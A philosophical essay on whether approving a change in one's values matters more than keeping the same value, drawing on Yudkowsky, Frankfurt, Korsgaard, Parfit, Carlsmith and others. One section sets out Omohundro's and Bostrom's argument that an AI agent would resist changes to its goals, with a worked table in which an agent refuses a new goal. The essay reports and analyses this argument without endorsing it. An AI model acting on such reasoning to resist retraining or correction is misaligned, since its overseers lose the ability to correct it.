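# Endorsing a Change of Value and Keeping the Same Value

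## Two questions about a value that has changed

People value things in the world as they picture it, and the picture can change. A believer who has tried to do God's will may lose her faith. Someone who prizes free choice may become convinced that every choice has physical causes reaching back before his birth. Someone who stated a value in the old terms then has to restate it in the new terms, drop it, or come to care about something else. Any such change raises two questions. Is it acceptable, and is the value the person holds afterwards the same one they held before?

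Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory, gives a simple example in *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. Suppose that our species valued warmth for its own sake. People would want the outside world to be warm, and merely feeling warm would not satisfy them, just as someone who wants his friends to be happy would not be satisfied with falsely believing that they are. Scientists then propose that heat is the disordered motion of particles. People try to picture this, find nothing lovely in jiggling particles, and reject the theory. Later, the scientists prove it.

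Yudkowsky describes two responses to the discovery that heat is the motion of particles. One is horror that heat doesn't exist, that there are only particles without temperature, and that our sense of warmth has always been an illusion. The other is to accept that a valuable thing can have parts. On this view, warm water is still as warm as before, its warmth consists of moving particles, and people should learn to feel about that motion as they felt about warmth. He calls the second response a *rescue*. When our picture of the world changes, a rescue keeps a value by attaching it to whatever the valued thing turns out to consist of.

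A *value* is something that an agent (a person, or anything else that pursues aims) cares about for its own sake and that guides the agent's choices. For example, someone may value warmth and want a coat only as a means to it. An agent's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things it thinks the world contains. An *ontology change* is a change in that set, such as when the agent learns that heat is molecular motion.

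The "utility function" of Yudkowsky's title is a term from decision theory for a rule that gives a number to each way the world could be, with higher numbers for the ways the agent prefers. The agent's ontology supplies the list of possible ways. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, described the trouble that follows when the list changes. He imagined an artificial agent that aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands the world through classical physics, in which temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent is given quantum physics instead, its new picture of the world may contain no atoms at all, so the old rule can no longer be applied. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and proposed a formal translation of the utility function as a remedy. Humans, unlike de Blanc's agent, have no utility functions to start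 with, as Yudkowsky concedes, since psychologists can catch them in inconsistent preferences. Anyone who wants to rescue a human utility function must first extract some reasonably coherent preferences from the inconsistent ones.

After the discovery, the lovers of warmth may respond in several ways. They may *reinterpret* their value, saying that they care about the motion of particles in warm things. They may *replace* it, losing interest in warmth and beginning to care about bright light, without pretending that they had wanted light all along. Or they may stop caring about warmth and put nothing in its place. Someone can keep saying "warmth" after his concern has moved elsewhere, so the word he uses does not settle which of these has happened. Calling a change a reinterpretation therefore implies that the old value is still there, which can be false.

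### Four combinations

*Endorsement* is an agent's considered approval of a change in its values. *Sameness of value* holds when the value after a change is the very value the agent held before it. Either can occur with or without the other, and ordinary life has examples of every combination.

A father wants his son to be happy, for the boy's own sake, and has always taken happiness to mean noise and company. He comes to see that his son is happiest alone with a book. He changes what he looks for and endorses that change, but he still holds the same value, his son's happiness.

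A lawyer who lives for winning cases has a daughter. Within a few years, the cases bore her and she lives for her child instead. She fully endorses this change, but the new value is a different one, and she would reject the suggestion that looking after her daughter is what winning had meant to her.

In the third, less familiar combination, a person keeps the same value but no longer endorses it. Suppose a woman has prized loyalty to her brother all her life, and she thinks of it as standing by him. Then she learns that standing by him had always required a silence that let him go on taking their parents' savings. Loyalty requires the same of her as before, but now that she sees what that is, she rejects it, though she still feels the pull whenever he telephones.

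In the last case, a teacher took up his work because he cared whether children learned. After ten years of inspections, he notices that he now cares about the school's place in the league table for its own sake, and he is ashamed. The value is different, and he does not endorse the change.

A determined interpreter can nearly always find some broad value that survived a change. Perhaps the lawyer valued a meaningful life from the start and merely found a better way to have one, in which case nothing was replaced. But by the same reasoning the teacher's value never changed either, since he has always wanted to succeed at something, and "the same value" then rules out almost nothing. The case of the loyal sister raises a more serious doubt. She may only ever have valued loyalty under a kinder description, so that what she rejects was never her value. Whether that is right depends on whether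 a value includes everything it in fact requires or only what its holder would have recognised in it.

If even one mixed case from each side holds up, answering one question does not settle the other. Someone who says "she approves of what she has become, so her values have not really changed" has left out a premise, and so has someone who says "this is not what you used to care about, so something has gone wrong". Approval might still be evidence that a value is the same, without guaranteeing that it is.

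### Whose approval, and when

The lawyer approves of her change now, but she might have been appalled if someone had described it to her ten years ago. People always judge a change from some standpoint, and whether they endorse it can depend on which one.

Legal scholars and economists encountered this problem when studying nudges, policies such as reminders and automatic enrolment that steer people's choices without removing any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein had said that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) examines the ambiguity in that test. The judgement could be the one people make before the nudge, the one they make after it, or the one they would make if they had all the relevant information and were free of bias. For changes of value, these are *prior*, *later* and *idealised* endorsement.

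In many cases the standpoints before and after the change agree. Sunstein's Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but forgets. His doctor sends text messages, he takes the medicines, and he is glad. He would have approved of the messages beforehand, and he approves of them now. Jonathan's case is harder. He liked talking on the telephone while driving until a set of vivid warnings put him off it, and he now cannot imagine why anyone would do it. He endorses the change now but did not endorse it beforehand, and the warnings themselves produced his approval. Still, he presumably never wanted to crash, so one can read the warnings as informing him about a danger he already cared to avoid. Gretchen's case cannot be read that way. She eats rich meals in her employer's cafeteria, knows that they are rich, and likes them. After the employer moves the salads to the front, she eats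 salad and likes that. Sunstein stipulates that she suffers from no bias, so the new arrangement corrected no mistake.

Another weakness of later endorsement is that a person may endorse whichever result she gets. In Sunstein's example, Mary prefers a cheap health plan with thin coverage if her employer enrols her in it by default. If the default were instead an expensive plan with full coverage, she would prefer that one. Her approval therefore can't be used to decide between them. Sunstein still thinks later endorsement is a constraint, because it rules out nudges whose results people dislike. He also quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero "loved Big Brother". This is also later endorsement, but it counts for very little because it follows torture.

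Idealised endorsement is meant to do better. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents Yudkowsky's version. In its simplest case, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if he knew what you know. Yudkowsky starts from how a person decides now and considers what they would decide if they knew more facts, had more time to consider arguments, and understood themselves better, with somewhat more self-control. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.

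On this theory, a pill that made you think murder was right would not make it right. What is right for you is fixed by your mind as it is now, and the person who had taken the pill would want something different. The later self's approval therefore gains no weight from coming later. But the theory must distinguish arguments that persuade from stimuli that tamper with the brain. Yudkowsky does this by asking which conditions we would ourselves endorse as marking a valid argument, so idealised endorsement depends on a more ordinary kind of endorsement.

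Philosophers of autonomy face a similar regress. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman brought up to believe that women should be subordinate to men, who on reflection approves of her own submissiveness. She judges by values that the same upbringing gave her, and one can ask whether those values are truly hers either. Harry Frankfurt, whose account of autonomy depends on a person's attitude to her own motives, first tried to halt the regress with "decisive commitments". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* records that he then tried "satisfaction", meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. Orwell's hero seems to be satisfied in that sense.

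### The same in what sense

The other question, whether the value is still the same, can also be misread. People say of someone whose values have changed that she is "not the same person", which can lead us to confuse sameness of value with sameness of person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives the example of a woman called Baffles. If she lost much of her memory or changed greatly in character, we might ask whether she was still the person she had been. We would be assuming that she still exists and asking what sort of person she now is, which is different from asking what it takes for her to go on existing. The lawyer is the same human being as before her daughter's birth, but a different value is now at the centre of her life. Two people can also hold the same value, as when a daughter takes up her dead mother's cause. Sameness of value may still matter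 to sameness of person, because on some accounts a person continues to exist by passing on her mental features, including her preferences. A complete enough change of values could then put her survival in doubt.

"Same" can also mean either "alike" or "one and the same thing", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* explains. Things are qualitatively identical to the extent that they share properties. A poodle and a Great Dane are qualitatively identical to some degree because both are dogs, and two poodles are more so. Numerical identity holds only between a thing and itself. It is transitive, so if A is B and B is C, then A is C. It also obeys Leibniz's Law, which means that if A is B, whatever is true of A is true of B.

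The warmth example involves both kinds of sameness. My caring about warmth last year and my caring about it today are two episodes in my life, and they may resemble each other closely or loosely. Resemblance alone is too weak for sameness of value, since a love of warmth and a love of cold resemble each other in being concerns about temperature. The stricter question is whether what I care about now and what I cared about then are one thing under two descriptions, as the Evening Star and the Morning Star are one planet. A weaker relation, *continuity of value*, links a later value to an earlier one by overlap or by a chain of small steps, and it can come in degrees. Continuity that consists in overlap is not transitive, because each value in a series may share a good deal with the one before it while the last shares nothing with the first.

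### What the rescue principle claims

Yudkowsky presents his principle as "a normative principle rather than a descriptive theory", a claim about what people should go on valuing. He holds that if something we value turns out to be made of something else, our feelings about the first should transfer to the second unless there is a reason against it. This doesn't settle whether the value remains the same. Someone could follow the principle while believing that a concern for molecular motion is a new value, adopted because having it is better than having nothing.

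The default does not always hold. Suppose people had treated the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one valuable warmth. On learning that the two are physically unlike, they might keep valuing both or find that they no longer feel the same about them. Or suppose they had believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, and built a moral theory on the goodness of caloric. Yudkowsky advises them to set the theory aside, return to their plain liking for warmth, and attach that to what heat really is, rather than look for the real thing most like caloric, which might be electricity. He suggests the same for a person who defined goodness as what God commands and then stopped believing in God. In these cases part of what the person valued survives and part does not, and whether it is the same value may have no single answer until someone says which part is meant.

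Yet one of Yudkowsky's remarks sounds like a claim that the value stays the same. He says of the rescued case that the particles are no "consolation prize" for people who wanted real heat: "You have heat." Taken strictly, this is a true statement about heat. It is a statement about the value only if people cared about heat, whatever it turned out to be, rather than heat as a basic ingredient of the universe. Yudkowsky thinks it silly to demand that the universe contain basic heat, but a silly demand can still be part of what somebody wanted. Arbital's passage on moral rightness helps somewhat. A hunter-gatherer who has never debated ethics has no commitment either way on whether rightness is an irreducible property, so learning that it is not need not disappoint him. If people who loved warmth likewise had no view about what it is made of, the discovery doesn't contradict their value, but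 they didn't choose to value molecular motion either.

There are three main views of how the two questions are related. The first is that endorsement is enough, so if an agent approves of the change from the right standpoint, there is no need to ask whether the value is the same. The second is that the original value must persist, because an agent that has come to want something else cannot give approval on behalf of what it first wanted. The third draws on Derek Parfit's argument that identity is not what matters in a person's survival, and holds that continuity of value matters more than strict sameness.

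## The view that endorsement is enough

People who think endorsement is enough believe that once an agent approves of a change of value on reflection, no important question about the change remains. The lawyer who once lived for winning cases now lives for her daughter, and she approves of the change. Suppose a philosopher proves to her that her new value is different from the old one. If this troubles her, she may stop approving. If it doesn't, it is hard to see why she should act on it. Either way, the difference between the two values affects what she should do only by affecting what she endorses. Supporters of the view think this is true of every change of value.

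This argument needs the premise that things are important to a person only because of what she cares about. Frankfurt (2005) defends it in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*. He argues that because many differences are trivial, a thing is important only if it makes an important difference. To know whether something is important, we would then already have to know which differences are important, and the same problem arises about those. Frankfurt thinks this regress can stop only at what people actually care about. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about health. By the same reasoning, keeping her old value is important to the lawyer only if she cares about keeping it, or about something that depends on keeping it.

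Someone who thinks cruelty matters whether or not anybody minds it will reject Frankfurt's premise. But he has no obvious reason to ask whether the new value is the same as the old one either, because he would judge the new value on its merits, and a bad value is no better for being old.

### Who endorses, and what they endorse

Frankfurt's account of endorsement grew out of the idea that people have desires about their desires. His 1971 article describes an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to act on that desire. The addict has a *second-order volition*, a desire about which of his desires should lead him to act. Lecture notes from Pomona College contrast the addict with Frankfurt's *wanton*, who has no second-order volitions.

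In the later lectures, the central notion is *identification*. A person identifies with a desire when he accepts it as his own and gives it some place, however low, among his priorities; if he disowns it, he gives it no place at all. Frankfurt imagines suddenly finding in himself a desire to kill the son he loves. The desire is real, but he recoils from it and concludes that he has no reason to act on it, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. On this account, the person endorses as he is now, and he accepts a particular desire or disposition, wherever it came from.

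Acceptance of this kind can fall well short of approval. Frankfurt allows that people sometimes accept their motives "in weary resignation", and Holton's *Identification* (2009) cautions against treating identification as essentially a matter of endorsement. A man may accept that he is competitive without thinking well of it. Anyone who appeals to Frankfurt to defend a change of value therefore has to add approval. It is also unclear why acceptance should settle anything, since a person can have doubts about what he accepts. Gary Watson complained in 1975 that Frankfurt's appeal to decisive commitments was arbitrary, and Frankfurt conceded, according to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, that this early account was "terribly obscure".

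Christine Korsgaard asks more of the agent. In *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 lectures, she argues that a motive gives a person a reason only if it survives reflection. She finds a first version of this test in David Hume. On Hume's version, our moral feelings have authority over us if we are still glad to have them after learning where they come from. Korsgaard thinks the test is too coarse when people apply it to their feelings in general.

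Korsgaard imagines an attorney going through the papers of a rich client who left his money to medical research. The attorney finds a later, valid will leaving everything to a worthless nephew, and she could easily suppress it. She has read Hume, so she knows that she disapproves of injustice because unjust acts usually do harm, and she can see that this one would do good. Being glad in general that she has this disapproval gives her no reason to obey it here. For this reason, as a Japanese summary of Korsgaard's lecture "The Authority of Reflection" explains, Korsgaard has the agent test each impulse rather than the disposition behind it. At the moment of choice, the agent endorses acting on that particular impulse, on a principle she can will as a law for herself.

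In his commentary on Korsgaard, *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Thomas Nagel says that such a person faces a new decision each time she notices something about herself, because she has to ask whether it is really a reason to act. If she notices that her value has changed, she must respond to that fact too, and knowing it does not tell her how. This is probably the best support for the view that endorsement is enough. Nagel also asks why the reflective self has to grant or withhold endorsement at all. For the lawyer, the reason is practical, since she will spend this evening either at the office or at home. She could do either without reflecting, but once she asks herself which she should do, she needs an answer.

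Frankfurt and Korsgaard leave the decision to the agent as she is, and she may be badly informed. *Ideal-adviser theories* give it to a better-informed version of her. In Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched, misses home, and wants a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. If he knew everything about his body and his circumstances, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids. The informed Lonnie considers what he would want the actual Lonnie to want, rather than what he wants for himself, because knowing everything gives him different needs. A change of value passes this test if the informed self would want the actual person, in her situation, to have the new value.

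In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis requires the endorser to imagine a thing fully, rather than to know more facts about it. He takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, and he holds that a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it when we had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Someone might know many facts about life as a nurse on a night ward without having imagined living it. Lewis writes of what *we* would value, so his endorser is people like us rather than a single adviser, and he admits that other people might be disposed to value other things.

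Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a similar theory, and Arbital lists Railton's theory among its closest antecedents. Yudkowsky's endorser is the person as she would become if she started from her current mind and had more knowledge and thought. Arbital compares working out what is right to counting apples. Someone can miscount six apples on a table and then correct himself, but the number of apples stays the same. Similarly, a person can be wrong about what she would endorse after more thought, and she can find out more about it.

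Arbital gives an example of why we shouldn't just go by what people approve of today. It imagines the ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligent machine. They would have told it to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. They would have done better to allow for the chance that knowledge and argument would change their minds.

### Changing the subject on purpose

A critic might say that someone who ends up with a different value has merely changed the subject. Philosophers make the same complaint about *conceptual engineering*, the deliberate revision of a concept to improve it. Suppose a campaigner revises "happiness" to mean living well rather than feeling good. If she denies that an idle but contented man is happy and her neighbour insists that he is, they may disagree only about the word. Herman Cappelen and others have tried to explain *topic continuity*, which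 is how people can still be discussing the same subject after such a revision.

In *Verbal disputes and topic continuity* (2020), Knoll argues that none of these accounts removes the danger of merely verbal disputes, and that they make such disputes easier to overlook. Knoll would accept this danger when revising concepts, because changing the topic is often worth the risk, and proposes that the main goal of conceptual engineering should be to change topics for the better.

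Korsgaard, discussing the philosopher Bernard Williams, describes a case that fits this proposal. People who gave up the ideals of masculinity and femininity wanted everyone to stop talking in those terms, because people who held themselves to the ideals did not flourish. They did not argue that aggressiveness is feminine after all. A defender of endorsement can treat other values the same way. A man who grew up ready to fight a duel for his honour may come to care about honesty instead. He can say that he now cares about something else, and that it is better, without pretending that honour had meant honesty all along.

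But Knoll's argument is about concepts, and giving up a value can do more harm than giving up a topic. Somebody can take up medieval bridges again fifty years after historians lose interest in them, whereas a man who stops caring about an old friend may leave that friend with nobody else. The man's approval of his new interests does not make up for that, although someone who thinks endorsement is enough would reply that a reflective person considers the friend before approving.

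### When the standpoints disagree

Prior and later endorsement can conflict. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines an altruist who learns that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or obvious logical errors. He would refuse the change today, but after reading the novel he would think it had shown him a more compelling way to live. Asking what he would want with full information doesn't resolve the conflict, because someone still has to decide whether full information includes reading the novel.

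If Frankfurt is right about caring, such conflicts will be common. Someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it and is inclined to revive the desire if it starts to fade, whereas someone with an idle wish to flick a crumb off the table would not mind losing the wish. A person will therefore tend to approve of whichever value she cares about at the time, opposing its loss before the change and opposing a return to it once she has come to care about a different one.

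One could require that a person approve of the change both before and after it. That would protect the altruist from the novel, but it would also rule out changes that most of us welcome. For example, a bigot who hates the idea of respecting his neighbours could never acceptably come to respect them.

A better reply is that nobody has to choose among standpoints from a position outside them all. Frankfurt argues that a person who suspended all her convictions could not begin to ask what she should care about. The altruist has to decide whether to open the book, and he decides with the values he has now. He may take his later self's approval into account, as he might take a friend's advice, but his later self takes no part in the decision.

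This works for someone deciding about his own future. It helps a parent or doctor less when they could bring about a change in someone else, because that person may judge the change one way beforehand and the opposite way afterward, and isn't the one deciding at either point. It also offers little reassurance to someone looking back on a change, since she has to judge it partly by the values it gave her.

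### Approval that somebody else produced

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a well-known case of this kind. Ann is a tireless philosopher who came to her devotion through her own reflection. Beth is just as gifted but works less because she also cares about other things. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he hires brainwashers, who study Ann and then, without Beth's knowledge, give Beth Ann's priorities and erase her competing values. When Beth next reflects on her life, she fully approves of devoting it to philosophy. If present approval were enough to make a value one's own, Beth would be in the same position as Ann, but Mele thinks she is not.

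Frankfurt's account commits him to treating the two women alike, and he defends doing so. Aristotle held that people are responsible for their characters to the extent that they helped form them. Frankfurt replies that a person becomes responsible for his character by taking responsibility for it. If someone renounces a bad habit he brought on himself and struggles against it, Frankfurt says he remains responsible for having started it but not for its continuing. By the same reasoning, a person can make a trait his own even if he did nothing to produce it. Causes outside our control lie behind everything we do, and Frankfurt sees no reason why such causes, or even blind chance, could not give someone a wholehearted will.

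A remark in Frankfurt's 1971 article points the other way. In a passage quoted in the notes from Pomona College, he writes that a person may feel the lack of a free will on realising that the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "only a happy chance". Beth might feel this lack if she heard about the dean.

Pointing out that everyone's values have outside causes does not quite answer Mele either, since Ann's do too. The dean's method bypassed Beth's ability to weigh and revise what she cared about, whereas Ann used her own ability to do so in arriving at her values.

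John Christman builds this difference into his test. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he holds that a desire is a person's own only if she did not resist the process that gave it to her, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. When she considers that process, she must be free of self-deception and of influences that disable her judgement. She need not have chosen her values or be grateful for how she got them. A woman whose parents made her practise the violin every day may look back on those years without objection, while Beth might well object on learning what happened to her.

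Thorough brainwashers would also make Beth content with her brainwashing. Christman's condition about disabled judgement is meant to deal with this, but applying it requires a standard of sound reflection that does not come from Beth's present approval. The view that endorsement is enough can therefore be defended against Mele's case only if endorsement is limited to approval that the agent reached with her critical abilities intact.

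The case does not show that the value must also stay the same. Ann's love of philosophy may have replaced a passion for chess after much thought, and that would not put her in Beth's position. If the brainwashers had removed only Beth's fear of public speaking and left her values alone, they would still have wronged her by acting without her consent. But what they did in Mele's version seems worse, perhaps partly because Beth no longer cares about things that were dear to her and had no say in giving them up.

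### Several ways to idealise

A natural way to deal with both conflict and manipulation is to ask what the agent would approve of under ideal conditions, starting from her mind as it was before anyone tampered with it. This works only if there is a definite answer to which conditions are ideal.

David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), doubts that one adviser could know what all the lives open to a person are like. We can learn what some lives are like only by living them, and knowing one life can get in the way of knowing another. Life in a closed religious community feels as it does partly because the members have known nothing else, so an adviser who remembers other ways of living cannot share their experience. Even if she could forget each life before beginning the next and recover all the memories at the end, nobody knows how she would react to recovering them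 together, or whether the order of the lives would affect her verdict.

Connie Rosati makes a related point in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). How people respond to information depends on their personalities. A timid adviser and a bold one could know the same facts about a life at sea and recommend different things. If we give the adviser every trait she would need to appreciate every possible life, she may become someone whose advice the actual person has no reason to take.

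Carlsmith describes a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favourite world consists of complex patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirror-like machines. It admits that it cannot explain the appeal to the present Carlsmith, and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious, or it may have become an alien with a human past. We cannot tell which without some way of distinguishing improvement from corruption.

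Carlsmith considers whether the facts alone could determine what a person ends up valuing. Knowing the facts does not settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake, and the order in which someone learns the facts may affect which values they end up with. He gives the everyday example of someone who meets Suzy, an admirer of the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. With a different companion, that person might have come to care about other things.

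We could instead rely on the person's present attitudes to reflection, as Yudkowsky does when he asks which conditions we would endorse as marking a valid argument. But people are often torn about how to reflect. Even when they aren't, we need to explain why a desire about one's desires should overrule those desires. And if a person's present attitudes determine which procedure is right, she can never discover that she was wrong to trust it.

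Appealing to a person's idealised attitudes is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what those attitudes are. It is also not enough that a person approves of the procedure after going through it. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might well say that the brainwashing showed her what is really valuable.

Defenders of idealisation can reply that the different procedures may agree about a lot. Carlsmith grants that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would put their resources into eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can say that doing so would be a mistake for him without settling on one procedure. This gives a test for changes of value that works only when the procedures agree. A person has good grounds for accepting a change if every reasonable way of idealising her leads her to approve of it, and good grounds for refusing if every one leads her to reject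 it.

In those cases, Carlsmith thinks a person has to choose. She can treat her idealised selves as advisers and decide how far to listen to each. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith answers that the friend may refuse to follow that self, even if the procedure that produced it had once seemed ideal to him. This keeps the final decision with the agent, but her approval then settles part of what she values instead of comparing the new value with an existing standard, so it is no evidence that she has met one.

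### Whether there is a fact about sameness

Someone who holds that endorsement is enough might deny that there is any fact about whether a value has stayed the same. Or she might accept that there is such a fact but hold that it gives nobody a reason to act unless somebody cares about it.

Carlsmith's discussion gives the denial some support. He contrasts humans with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written the goal of making paperclips into a specific part of its design. They could make Clippy more intelligent and then check whether the goal was still there. Human values are not written down anywhere in this way. If a person's values are whatever reflection would make of her present tangle of wants and habits, then before she reflects there may be no definite value for a later one to match.

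There is also evidence that approval affects people's judgements of sameness. Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* reports that people were more willing to call a man the same person after a brain injury if he had changed from cruel to kind than if he had changed from kind to cruel. But that finding concerns persons rather than values, and people can be biased about a question even when it has a true answer.

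Frankfurt and Yudkowsky cannot easily deny that there are facts about whether a value has stayed the same. Frankfurt describes caring as a commitment to maintaining a desire over time, so there must be a fact about whether the desire has lasted. Yudkowsky's example of the murder pill makes sense only if the person's aims before and after taking it are different. The opening argument for endorsement does not require denying such facts either, because its premise was that the lawyer's new value was different, and the question was why she should mind.

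The milder position is therefore better, but it still matters whether the value stays the same. Some people approve of a change only because they believe their old value has survived it. The people who love warmth might agree to care about the motion of particles because they believe this is what they cared about all along. If they are wrong, their approval rests on a mistake. A fully informed adviser would have to know whether the value was the same before telling them whether to approve.

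## The view that the original value must persist

Suppose a drug would make people who love warmth indifferent to it and fond of bright light instead. Afterwards they would be content, perhaps more content than they are now, but the world would be cold. If a doctor offered them the drug and assured them that they would approve of the result, they could fairly answer that they wanted warmth, not just something they would approve of.

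People who think the original value must persist build on this answer. They argue that caring about warmth means wanting warmth, which is different from wanting to be content with whatever one later approves of. If contentment had been the aim, the drug would be ideal, as would any other drug that made people pleased with what they already had. People who approve after taking the drug no longer want warmth, so their approval is not evidence that they got what they wanted.

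In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes some desires as conditional on their own persistence. I may want to swim when the moon rises, for example, but only if I still feel like swimming then. Other desires are unconditional. Suppose I meet a stranger on a train who tells me about her life's ambitions, and by the end of the journey I strongly want her to succeed. I know that we will never meet again and that my desire will fade, but I want her to succeed even after I stop caring. The view applies to unconditional concerns like this one.

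### The young Russian

The standard example is Parfit's. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her, and if he loses them he wants her to think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise.

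Most of us think a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him. Parfit compares a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general later orders a retreat, they should retreat. The wife might think her husband's judgement is clouded, like a smoker's when he begs for the cigarettes he asked her to withhold. If she does not, Parfit argues that she can consider herself bound only if she regards the promise as owed to the young man she married, an earlier self whom her cynical husband cannot speak for.

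Tobia (2015), reporting an experiment on the case in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, points out that Parfit does not claim that the two Russians are numerically different people. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) objects that the case is more complicated than Parfit supposes, and that living by his view of persons might be harder than he allows.

The view about values does not depend on the idea of successive selves. The young man wants the peasants to have the land. If his ideals fade and he keeps the estate, the peasants go without it, whether or not he approves at fifty. His precaution therefore makes sense even if he is certain that he will be the same person then. It also shows that he most wants the land to change hands. If the document had been impossible to revoke, the peasants would have received all the land even if his ideals had faded. Only his remark that the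 ideals are essential to him suggests that he would mind losing them for their own sake.

It is less clear what his old ideals should mean to the older man. Parfit discusses a similar case, in which he spends fifty years working to save Venice and paying into a fund for its preservation. His desire to save the city is unconditional. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. If his desires counted equally no matter when in his life he had them, and counted for more the longer they lasted, he might have to keep paying for the few years he has left, although he doesn't want to and never will again. Parfit also says that from seven to twenty-four he wanted above all to be a poet, whatever he might want later. He no longer wants this, though he thinks no less of poetry, and most of us would find it hard to believe that he now has a strong reason to write poems.

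An original value therefore gives someone a strong reason to act on it while he still holds it, and a much weaker one once he no longer does. The older Russian may well owe the peasants the land, but if so, it is because they are poor or because his ownership is unjust, and the fact that he once wanted them to have it adds little to the obligation.

### Why an agent would guard its goal

The young man's precaution has a counterpart in decision theory. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all AI systems capable of improving themselves would protect their utility functions from modification. A new goal would change everything a system did from then on, and the system judges that future by its current goal. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagines an arsonist giving a book-loving agent the goal of burning books,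 which would make it work against its original goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists even an added goal, valuing checkers as well as chess, because it would then play less chess.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, which are its values, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. He calls this *goal-content integrity*. But he expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals, which are only means to its final goals, whenever it learns something useful.

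Suppose an agent values only warmth and can either keep this goal or switch to valuing only light. It predicts the following results.

| Choice | Units of warmth | Units of light |
|---|---|---|
| Keep valuing warmth | 100 | 20 |
| Switch to valuing light | 10 | 500 |

The agent refuses to switch because, by its old goal, keeping that goal scores 100 and switching scores 10. If it had switched, it would be glad, because by the new goal switching scores 500 and keeping the old one scores 20. Both calculations are correct. Only an agent that already valued a unit of light as highly as a unit of warmth would have reason to add the scores, which would give 120 for keeping and 510 for switching.

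The agent can work all this out beforehand. But it would approve of either result, just as Mary would prefer whichever health plan her employer chose for her, so its later approval does not count in favour of light.

The argument works only if the agent foresees that a new goal would change its behaviour. If the agent wrongly expected to keep producing warmth, it would predict 100 units either way and have no objection to the new goal. The agent must also score every future by its present goal. An agent that scored each future by the goal it would have in that future would compare 100 units of warmth with 500 units of light, and it would switch.

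The goal must also concern the world and not the agent's own record of success. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. A robot whose goal is to make that number as large as possible can raise it without playing, but doing so achieves nothing for a robot whose goal is to win games. The lovers of warmth resemble the robot that wants to win. An agent whose goal was to approve of its situation would resemble the robot that wants a large number, because it could get what it wanted by changing what it approves of.

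Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions in which an agent serves its goal by changing it. These exceptions suggest that the argument doesn't fully establish the view, because the agent protects its goal only as a means to warmth. If lamps gave off so much heat that valuing light would yield 150 units of warmth, the agent's old goal would give it a reason to switch. The argument supports only the narrower claim that a change should serve the old value, which usually, but not always, requires keeping that value.

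The argument also assumes that the agent can recognise warmth. Bostrom mentions that an agent whose ontology changes might rewrite its goal to carry it over into the new one. The reasoning above gives such an agent a strong motive to carry the goal over correctly, but does not establish what would make the result correct. Until the agent decides which motions of particles count as warmth, it cannot fill in the first column of the table.

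### What Strawson and Cohen add

The complaint that conceptual engineers merely change the subject began as an objection to Rudolf Carnap. He thought philosophers should practise *explication*, finding the defects in an everyday concept and replacing it with a better one. One of his examples was the step from our everyday judgement that one thing is warmer than another to the physicist's concept of temperature. In a 1963 passage quoted in Kocurek's *What Topic Continuity Problem?*, P. F. Strawson objected that rules for a scientific concept don't help someone puzzled about a concept we use outside science. To offer such rules, he wrote, is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject".

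In *Changing the Subject*, Sundell (2020) states the complaint simply. If I ask about one kind of thing and you tell me about another, you haven't answered my question. In Kocurek's example, a person is trying to find out what knowledge is, and a philosopher proposes revising the concept so that knowledge is justified true belief. The person can reply that she was asking about the concept she already had.

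The charge also applies to values whenever someone claims to have satisfied an old value by satisfying a revised one. Officials might, for example, redefine warmth as the average energy of moving particles and then announce that a scorched, lifeless planet is the warmest home anyone could want. Their concept may be excellent for physics, but the people who loved warmth can still say that they loved something else, which nobody has given them.

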